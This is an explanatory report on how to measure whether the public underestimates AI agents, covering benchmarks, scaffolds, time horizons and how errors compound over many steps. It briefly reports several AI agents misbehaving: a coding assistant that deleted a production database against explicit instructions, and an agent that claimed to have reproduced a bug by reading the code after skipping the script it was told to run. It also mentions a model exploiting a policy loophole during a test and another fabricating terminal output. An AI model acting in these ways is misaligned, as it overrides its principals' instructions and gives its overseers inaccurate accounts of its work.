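# Does the public underestimate what AI agents can do in multi-step tasks, and how can the gap be measured?

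## The claim and the terms it depends on

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task by acting, checking the result and acting again until the task is done. Today's agents run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. A chatbot uses the model to answer messages, while an agent uses it to issue commands that open files, run programs or fill in web pages, often for long stretches without human help. Companies sell agents for software engineering, research and customer service. Many people who work with agents think the public hasn't noticed how much they can do, a view the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set out in an April 2026 post.

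Whether that view is right matters to governments, workers and anyone who gives an agent access to important systems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: early rules can lock in measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A wrong idea of what agents can do today makes that choice harder. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) allows that workers may infer too much or too little from a system's size or price. They may then pass on an agent's errors or do by hand what it could have done. Misjudging agents also affects safety, because people decide how much access an agent gets. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite a case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database, which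 holds a business's live data, against explicit instructions. People who think agents are incapable of much have little reason to keep them away from such a database.

### One bug, from report to repair

*SWE-rebench* (2025), which collects repair tasks from public software projects, includes a record of an agent working on scikit-rf, a Python package for radio-frequency engineering. A user had reported a suspected bug in a plotting function. Two lines meant to prevent a numerical error tested the variable x, but the user thought they should test y and ended the report by asking, "Am I right?"

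A chatbot could answer that question with a yes and two corrected lines. The user would still have to find the right file, make the change and check that nothing else had broken. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, did all of this itself. It had a terminal and a few special commands for searching and editing files, and each reply had to contain some reasoning and exactly one command.

Its first command searched the project for the function's name and returned a file name and a line number, 4830, in a file of 8,517 lines. The agent opened the file at that line, found that the code matched the report and replaced the two faulty lines. Next it looked for the project's tests, the small programs developers use to check that software still works as it should. There were none in the top folder, but it found a tests folder one level down, listed its contents and ran what was in it. It then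 worked through a closing checklist, reported no new errors and declared the repair ready to submit.

The agent could not have opened line 4830 before the search returned that number. A task is multi-step when later steps depend on earlier results in this way. This is a small example from an old model, and the run was not flawless. The instructions recommended running a script to reproduce the error, but the agent wrote that it had reproduced it "via code inspection", meaning by reading the code. Current agents run the same loop for much longer, and researchers express that length as a time horizon, measured in hours of skilled human work.

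A model that is good at single replies may not be good in the loop. *SWE-rebench* also describes a run by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has strong results on code-writing tests. In the loop, it made up the terminal's responses instead of waiting for them and got stuck repeating the same formatting errors.

### What a score belongs to

The software around the model in that example is the scaffold, which engineers also call a harness. It writes each prompt, passes commands to the tools, returns the results and determines when to stop. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters.

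Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes an agent's closing message from the outcome. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The success rate is the share of attempts whose outcome meets the stated standard.

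Researchers disagree about how much of that rate comes from the scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the model among models of similar strength. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code. The scores of six leading models in the standard scaffold differed by only 4.9 points. Better models bring large gains too. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports a rise from 49.0% to 73.2% when developers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 and kept the same scaffold.

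Zhang and colleagues also say that their claim would be refuted if an experiment that crossed models with scaffolds found that the model mattered more. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports an experiment close to this one, with three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. If about half of all attempts succeed, 2.7% of the variance corresponds to a typical difference of about 8 percentage points between models, and 0.3% to about 3 points between scaffolds. The scaffold had a larger effect on the amount of text used. The model Kimi K3 needed twice as much text per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

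That result is some evidence against the general thesis, though it covers only one benchmark and three scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compared how the same models ranked under different scaffolds. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, the rankings scored 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, though the lower figure has a very wide margin of error. So nobody can say in general how many points a scaffold adds. A score still measures the model and scaffold together, and readers who attribute it to the model alone will sometimes be badly wrong.

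Testers also differ in elicitation, the effort they put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, scaffold and computing budget. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, companies that tune their own scaffolds report results 2–4% above those from the best open-source scaffolds with models of the same generation. A low score after little elicitation shows only that the model can do at least that well.

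### Three premises

The claim that the public underestimates agents is true only if all of these hold:

1. Current agents complete tasks of a certain length and kind at a certain rate.
2. The public expects a lower rate.
3. The difference remains when both sides are judging the same system, the same tasks and the same standard of success.

If people guess that an agent will complete 30 of 100 repair tasks and it completes 60, the perception gap (believed rate minus measured rate) is −30 percentage points. A negative gap means underestimation. But if those people had a free chatbot in mind, the gap compares a belief about one product with a measurement of another, and their belief about the chatbot may have been correct.

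This is possible because the best available system can be far more capable than the one most people use. Willison (2026), a software developer, points out that ChatGPT's voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, which dates the model to the GPT-4o era. In April 2026, while the voice mode still ran on that older model, OpenAI's paid coding agent, Codex, could spend an hour restructuring an entire code base. Someone who has used only the voice mode may judge it accurately and still not know that Codex exists, and better information about the voice mode would not correct that.

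Beliefs about the present also get mixed up with beliefs about the future. Someone can think that agents are clumsy today but will run whole companies in ten years, or that they are impressive today but close to their limit. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports a survey in which 1,100 people in Germany and 119 academic AI experts rated how likely various developments were within ten years. On a scale from −100 to +100, the experts averaged 25 and the public 13. The public was more sceptical than the experts about the coming decade, but this cannot show that it underrated the systems of 2024.

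The claim also depends on whether an agent has to succeed once, which is enough for a demonstration, or every time, which is what a customer needs. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row and a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Two people could agree on these figures, and one could still call the agent capable while the other called it unreliable.

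Even the average success rate doesn't show how consistently an agent solves the same tasks. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by taking p, the share of attempts at a task that succeed, and averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A steady agent that solves half the tasks every time and the rest never has a 50% success rate, as does an erratic agent that solves every task on half its attempts. The steady agent's consistency is 1 and the erratic agent's is 0. Over three attempts, the erratic agent solves an average of 87.5% of the tasks at least once, but only 12.5% every time. The steady agent scores 50% on both measures, and its user soon learns which tasks to give it.

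Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy had clearly risen. Their reliability index covers consistency, robustness to small changes, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. The models they tested are older than the strongest ones now on sale. If this pattern has held, sceptics who take "can do a task" to mean "does it every time" have underestimated agents by less than those who take it to mean "has ever done it".

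Finally, attitudes toward agents should be kept separate from beliefs about their capability, since a person can think agents extremely capable and dislike them for that reason. In the German survey, each participant rated 15 short scenarios for likelihood, risk and usefulness, and for whether the development would be good or bad. Among the public, the correlation between the likelihood and good-or-bad ratings was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. The good-or-bad rating correlated with perceived usefulness at 0.87 and with perceived risk at −0.75. Among experts, it correlated with likelihood at 0.39.

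A poll in which most people say AI worries them therefore doesn't show what they think it can do. The German data are indirect evidence, since the scenarios mix abilities with consequences (such as "AI creates many jobs") and nobody estimated how often a present-day system would complete a task. But they are enough to show that low expectations of AI can't be inferred from negative feelings about it.

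### Competence and performance

A success rate records what an agent did under certain conditions, but people who argue about AI often want to know what an agent is able to do. Cognitive scientists have long distinguished the two, using terms introduced by the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is the underlying capacity, and performance is what a person or system does with it on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives everyday examples. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" but has made a slip. Infants drop their toys as if they didn't understand gravity, yet they stare longer at an object floating in the air than at one resting on a surface, so poor control of their hands may explain the dropped toys.

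The distinction can also help confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, and one explanation was that they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim, who picked up some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract, so Nim's failure was much better evidence of a missing ability than the failure to speak.

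*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) applies the distinction between competence and performance to language models. It defines competence, without reference to knowledge, as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. A model can perform well without competence if the test answers were in its training data, much as a student can by cheating. It can also perform badly despite being competent, like a student who panics, if an instruction is unclear, a tool is missing or it has too little computing time. Anthropomorphism is the error of taking human-sounding output as proof of a human ability. Millière and Rathkopf call the opposite error anthropocentric bias, which means treating any failure as proof that the ability is absent, or dismissing a success because the model achieved it by a method humans don't use.

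In one comparison, people beat language models at handling sentences nested inside other sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. Tests of agents go wrong in similar ways. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in all of many attempts, the task is usually broken. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking problem because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off.

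If a defender of AI can blame every failure on the test conditions, no test can count against a model. Nim's teachers showed how to avoid this problem by naming the obstacle, removing it and testing again. An explanation that blames the conditions deserves little weight unless it has passed such a test.

The claim about the public is best tested on performance, because testers can count an agent's successes and survey respondents can guess the count. The survey question therefore needs to specify the elicitation, such as the prompt, tools and time the agent is given. The same model has a lower success rate with a bare prompt and a short time limit than with good tools and an hour to work. Someone who guesses the lower rate has underestimated only the better-equipped agent, and may not have known that such an agent was for sale.

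## What MMLU and similar question tests measure, and what they miss

Before companies sold agents, researchers compared language models by giving them exams. One of the most widely cited is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues published in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) to find out how much models had learned from their training text. It is a static knowledge test, meaning that the model answers separate questions with known answers, each in one reply.

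MMLU has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, medicine and US foreign policy. Students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25%.

In one of the medical questions, a surgeon removes a man's thyroid gland because of cancer and ties off several bleeding vessels on the left side of his neck. The man's blood calcium is now low, and the test-taker must choose which damaged vessel explains this. The options are a branch of the costocervical trunk (A), a branch of the external carotid artery (B), a branch of the thyrocervical trunk (C) and a tributary of the internal jugular vein (D). The answer is C, because an artery from that trunk supplies the parathyroid glands, which regulate calcium.

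To score a question like this, Hendrycks and colleagues put up to five solved questions from the same subject before it and ended the prompt with "Answer:". They counted whichever of the four letters the model gave the highest probability as its answer. If C is correct, a model that gives it 40% and the other letters 20% each earns the same point as one that gives it 99%. The model's answer doesn't affect the next question, so MMLU contains no multi-step tasks.

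Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, scored 34.5% on MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, using top exam candidates' results where they had them and educated guesses elsewhere. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, averaged 43.9%, with 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry. It did worst on subjects that involve calculation. In one example, it correctly stated the order of arithmetic operations but then gave 3 as the answer to (1 + 1) × 2. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that it learned facts more easily than procedures.

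### How scores rose and levelled off

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Lee (2026) writes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and that AI companies have stopped reporting the result. Researchers call this saturation, meaning that leading systems score so near the top that the benchmark no longer separates them.

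Lee suggests that random noise could account for the remaining differences. Sampling error alone can't explain them, because it is only about half a percentage point either way for a score of 90% on MMLU's 14,079 scored questions. Any larger noise has to come from something else, such as the wording of the prompt or faults in the questions.

Test makers responded to saturation with harder exams. MMLU-Pro offers up to ten options per question instead of four. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions that most non-experts get wrong even with a search engine. Humanity's Last Exam, which Hendrycks helped to create, covers many subjects, like MMLU, but is much harder. When it came out in early 2025, the best model scored 13.4%, and by April 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 had reached 44.7%. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond, a selection of GPQA's questions, were still in use in September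 2026. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, includes both in the nine tests behind the overall score in its profile *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

Harder questions don't keep a test useful for long. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

### Wrong keys and leaked questions

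MMLU scores stop short of 100% partly because some answers in its key are wrong. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 5,700 of the questions, 100 from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of the whole test contains errors. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of its sampled questions, including 33% with a wrong answer in the key and 14% that were unclear. Some chemistry questions had lost an option because a computer program wrongly read part of the question as option A. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include.

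If the estimate is right, about 914 of the 14,079 scored questions are faulty. GPT-4.1 got roughly 1,380 wrong. If those included all the faulty ones, about two thirds of its apparent mistakes were due to faulty questions. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is only about 210 questions, much smaller than the estimated number of faulty ones.

Lee takes 93% as roughly the highest score a model can get without cheating. The limit is slightly higher, because a model with perfect knowledge would match some faulty answer keys by luck. If it matched one in four, it would score about 95%.

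Errors in the questions can also change which model looks best. Gema and colleagues compared ten leading models on the virology sample. The models scored between 55% and 60% on the full sample, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came eighth. On the questions without errors, it scored 93% and tied for first.

Wrong answer keys mostly lower scores, but contamination, the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data, raises them. MMLU is vulnerable to contamination because its questions came from public websites and models learn from text on the web. A model that knows a subject should do worse on questions with a wrong key, and Gema and colleagues found that models did in most subjects. In professional law and formal logic, though, some models did as well or better on those questions, which may mean that they had memorised the key.

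The law result can be explained without memorisation, because faulty law questions often don't say they are about US law, and a model that assumes US law will match the answer key without having seen it. Memorisation is more plausible in formal logic, where the key to one question marks a formula as correct and an equivalent formula as incorrect. But the sample had only between 10 and 20 faulty questions in each of these subjects, so this is weak evidence of contamination and can't show how many points it adds to scores.

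Other benchmarks run the same risk. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts and found that 38.2% reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams. The more often test makers reuse a question, the more likely it is to appear in a model's training data.

### What a score is evidence of

A test with an error-free answer key and secret questions could still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% of the papers that introduced a benchmark offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because reviewers sometimes coded the same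 paper differently. Agreement between two reviewers averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to be easy to handle on paper, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it handles larger ones.

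Validity also depends on what someone concludes from a score. A correct answer to the thyroid question is reasonable evidence that a model knows some anatomy, but poor evidence that it could look after the patient, which would involve ordering blood tests, waiting for results and changing the treatment if the calcium stayed low. Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU to measure knowledge acquired in training, and it did this well for several years, but the score doesn't measure how much of a professional's job a model can do.

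People make that mistake easily because exam scores are a better guide to practical skill in humans. Someone who passes a medical licensing exam has usually spent years training on hospital wards as well as studying, so the score also suggests practical skills that the exam doesn't test. A language model that passes the same exam may have learned the facts without those skills.

### Misled in both directions

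The table lists MMLU scores alongside time horizons, here meaning the length of task that a model completes about half the time. The time horizon estimates come from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, and are based mostly on software tasks. Lee gives exact MMLU scores for the first two models. For the other three, the table gives the range of scores for leading models since 2024.

| Model | Released | MMLU score | Time horizon |
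|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 32.4% | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86.4% | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 88–93% | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 88–93% | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 88–93% | 12 hours (range 5–66) |

A model can score close to people on MMLU without being able to do the work they do. GPT-4 came within a few points of the estimate for human experts, but on METR's tasks it managed only about four minutes' worth of an expert's work. GPT-2, after extra training on other question sets, scored almost as high as the Mechanical Turk workers. Those workers had found a job online, followed the instructions and finished it, while GPT-2 had a time horizon of two seconds.

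The later rows are misleading in the other direction. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the time horizon grew 120-fold and the MMLU score rose by 54 points. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 180-fold and the score rose by at most 7 points. The horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is very uncertain because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made an upper limit hard to set. Even at five hours, the bottom of the range, the horizon would have grown 75-fold since GPT-4.

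The length of software task a model could finish was still growing quickly in 2024, but someone who followed only MMLU could have concluded that progress had almost stopped. That may be nearly true of the knowledge MMLU tests, where models had little left to gain.

### The same problems as questions and as tasks

MMLU and METR's tasks differ in subject as well as in form, so the table can't show how much the form matters. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by giving six models the same problems both as questions and as agent tasks.

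The problems are about false beliefs. In the classic psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. To predict where Sally will look, a child has to realise that Sally still believes the marble is in the basket. Slater and colleagues instead asked the model to create a false belief, such as making Ava believe the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby. The model can send characters in and out of rooms, move objects and change their settings. The characters always do as the model directs, and they learn only from what they witness. The model could bring Ava into the kitchen to see the machine, send her away and then move the machine to the lobby.

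For the question form, the researchers generated a story in which such events had already happened and asked the model about each part of the goal, such as where the machine is and where Ava thinks it is. A model passed only if it answered every question correctly. In the agent form, it passed only if every part of the goal held at the end. The harder problems combined two or three goals or involved beliefs about other people's beliefs. The table covers the 440 problems that involved a false belief, and its totals are sums of the item counts that Slater and colleagues report.

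| Model | Passed as questions | Passed as agent task | Passed only as questions | Passed only as agent task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 338 | 350 | 62 | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 355 | 209 | 172 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 356 | 160 | 222 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 370 | 148 | 238 | 16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 44 | 1 | 44 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 0 | 32 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed more than 80% of the problems when they were posed as questions, but only 34% to 48% when they were posed as agent tasks. These models could usually work out what Ava believed once the events were over, but they often failed to arrange the events themselves. Anyone who used their answers to the questions to predict their success as agents would have greatly overestimated it.

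GPT-5 did about equally well in both forms, passing 77% of problems as questions and 80% as agent tasks. It was the only model to beat a group of 40 human participants, who did only the agent form. But it often passed different problems in the two forms. It passed 276 problems in both, compared with about 269 expected if success in one form were unrelated to success in the other. When GPT-5 failed the questions, it failed the matching agent task 27% of the time, against 20% overall. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 69% and 53%, so its wrong answers were a better sign that it would fail the agent task.

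Slater and colleagues don't know why GPT-5 differs. They suggest that models with more training as agents may cope better with a problem in that form. Some of the mismatches may also come from inconsistency between attempts, and the experiment's world of rooms and obedient characters is far simpler than a workplace. The experiment does show that changing only the form of a problem can more than halve a model's success rate, and that the size of the drop varies greatly between models.

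### Rankings and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Defenders of question tests can still argue that the tests rank models correctly, even if they reveal little about what each model can do, because better models tend to do better at nearly everything. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Tests of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often produced rankings about as similar as those from two tests of the same capability.

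That supports the defender, but it also casts doubt on what the tests actually measure. If a knowledge test and a reasoning test rank models the same way, neither clearly isolates the ability it is meant to measure. BBQ, a test of social bias, produced rankings closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests.

Desai and colleagues left out every benchmark with more than one turn to save computing power, so their study doesn't cover multi-step agent tasks. They also found that tests with the same format sometimes agreed more closely than tests of the same concept, so switching from questions to actions might well change how models rank. In the false-belief experiment, the two Haiku models scored far below the rest in both forms, but the four stronger models ranked in exactly the opposite order when tested as agents. The gap between the first and last of those four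 was only 7 percentage points in the question form, compared with 46 in the agent form.

Combining many tests can give a more dependable ranking. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, merges 41 benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method can compare models that took different tests. If models A and B take an easy test, and B and C take a hard one, B's two scores show how much harder the second test is, which puts A and C on the same scale.

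The formula comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the values of C, D and α together from the published scores, then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to fix the scale.

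ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 should score 25% on it, and one at 150 should score 72%. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the same two models should score 39% and 59%. The formula also shows how a benchmark saturates. On ARC-AGI, a model at 165 should score about 98.4% and one at 175 about 99.8%. Going from 140 to 150 adds 47 points to the score, but going from 165 to 175 adds little more than one, so only a harder benchmark can reveal that second gain.

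Epoch AI's index tracked practical progress better than MMLU did. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. GPT-4 scores 126.2 on the index and has a horizon of four minutes, so the rule predicts 39 minutes for o1, which scores 142.7. METR's estimate was 40. For GPT-5, the rule predicts 1.8 hours, against an estimate of 3. For Claude Opus 4.6, which scores 155.0, it predicts 3.6 hours, below the bottom of METR's range. The relationship seems to have changed, although GPT-4's score is uncertain by four or five points, enough to change each prediction by nearly a factor of two. The index also includes software engineering benchmarks, so its successes are weak evidence that question tests alone can track practical progress.

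Someone deciding whether to hand a task to a model needs to know how often it would succeed, and even a perfect ranking of models doesn't show that. If every model's success rate fell by half, the ranking would stay the same. A ranking therefore can't be used to measure the perception gap, which requires comparing people's estimates with measured success rates.

A single score also hides differences between kinds of work. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on the software benchmarks alone. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the same overall score on its own index as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But on long knowledge-work projects, Astra was about 90 Elo points ahead, which means winning about 63% of direct comparisons.

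A model can also rank first and still not be good enough for a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

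## How small errors add up over many steps

In a multi-step task, unlike a test made up of separate questions, one mistake can spoil everything after it. An agent that edits the wrong file early in a bug fix may carry out the next 40 steps perfectly and still hand in a broken program.

The simplest model assumes that every step has the same probability of success, p, regardless of what happened before, and that any failed step ruins the whole task. Two steps then both succeed with probability p × p, and n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. An agent finishes a task half the time when pⁿ = 0.5, which gives a task length of n = ln 0.5 / ln p steps.

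| Success per step | 10-step task | 100-step task | 1,000-step task | Length finished half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost never | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

An agent with a 99% success rate per step fails 63% of 100-step tasks. At 99.9% per step, it fails 10% of them, and the task length it can complete half the time grows tenfold. When the success rate per step is close to 100%, that length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

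Pessimists and optimists have both used this arithmetic. In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the length of task a model can finish may keep doubling even as its gains on single steps shrink to almost nothing, so short tests can make progress seem to stall when it hasn't.

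### A test with running totals

To check how models behave in practice, Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which every step is equally easy. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. The model only had to do many simple additions without a mistake, which required no outside knowledge or planning.

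In a test of seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant 99% success rate per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half the runs to contain a mistake. That calculation doesn't account for the drop in the models' accuracy on individual turns as the runs went on.

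Two possible causes were the growing length of the conversation and the models' own earlier mistakes. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the conversation to vary how many earlier totals were wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total came before, so an inserted error didn't automatically make later turns wrong. With a fully correct record, three very large models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were still almost perfect at turn 100. They made more mistakes on that turn when the record contained more wrong totals. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

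Ordinary models did worse as errors built up in their earlier answers, even when asked to write out their reasoning before answering. Qwen3 models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, did just as well at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models without that training.

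Sinha and colleagues then measured how many additions a model could do in one reply and still get the right total at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Under the pⁿ model, those lengths imply success rates per addition of 99.990%, 99.948% and 99.814%. GPT-5 is less than 0.2 percentage points more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro on a single addition, but it can do about 18 times as many. These are 2025 models, and adding numbers is much simpler than office work, where an agent also has to decide what to do next.

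### Half-lives

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed measuring a task's length by the minutes a skilled person would need, and tested the idea on METR's results for 170 tasks. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes, its success rate halves every time the task grows by a fixed length, which Ord called the agent's half-life. With a half-life of T minutes, the success rate on a task of t minutes is 0.5^(t/T).

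An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work would then have a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Higher success rates require much shorter tasks. A task can be only about a third as long as the agent's half-life for 80% success, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%. An agent with a half-life of one hour would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 52 seconds or less.

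The data didn't quite fit a constant failure rate, which would make the task length for 80% success about three times shorter than the length for 50%. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that it was four to six times shorter. Human results didn't fit either. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, so a constant failure rate would give them about 6% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data might mix people of different ability.

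Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

success rate = e^(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the time scale and κ determines how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if κ is 1, as Ord had proposed, and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, including values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and a value of about 0.37 for people. In February 2026 Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up his proposal of a constant rate.

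The shape of the curve matters most to someone who needs high reliability. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would finish 6% of four-hour tasks if κ is 1, and 20% if κ is 0.6. But it would reach 99% success on tasks of about 52 seconds if κ is 1, and only about three seconds if κ is 0.6. Hamilton found that the type of curve METR uses fits the data about equally well, and Ord notes that it puts the task length for 99% success 20 times higher than Hamilton's curve does. The existing data can't show which curve is right, so any claim about how long an agent can work with 99% reliability is mostly a guess.

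### Some tasks are harder than others

If success rates level off as tasks get longer, that doesn't prove that agents fail less often as they get further into a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 99.9% chance of success at each step, and half are hard, with a 95% chance. An agent would finish 46% of 100-step tasks, almost all of them easy. If every task were equally difficult, doubling the length would square that rate, giving 21%. With this mix, the agent would instead finish 41% of 200-step tasks, because it would still finish most of the easy ones. The failure rate per step would appear to fall with task length, although it is constant within every task.

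Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the kinds of curve METR and Hamilton fitted can't rule out a failure rate that rises within each task, however much data they are fitted to. Repeated attempts are more informative. Zhao cites Drew Nguyen and William Fithian's finding that when agents tried the same METR task several times, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if they were independent.

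Failures also cluster within a single attempt. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 long web tasks, many based on people's real browsing histories. One task is to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, including a game at each, travel, accommodation and local food. The tasks have about six requirements each on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, met 69% of the requirements. If success on each requirement had been independent of the others, it would have completed about 10–15% of the tasks in full, but it completed 44.5%. Multiplying an average success rate by itself can therefore greatly underestimate how often an agent completes whole tasks.

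The pⁿ model still describes many controlled tests well. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tracked success as tasks grew longer in 36 combinations of model and task. A pⁿ-type curve fitted best in 28 of them. In the other eight, success held up until the task reached a certain length and then dropped sharply.

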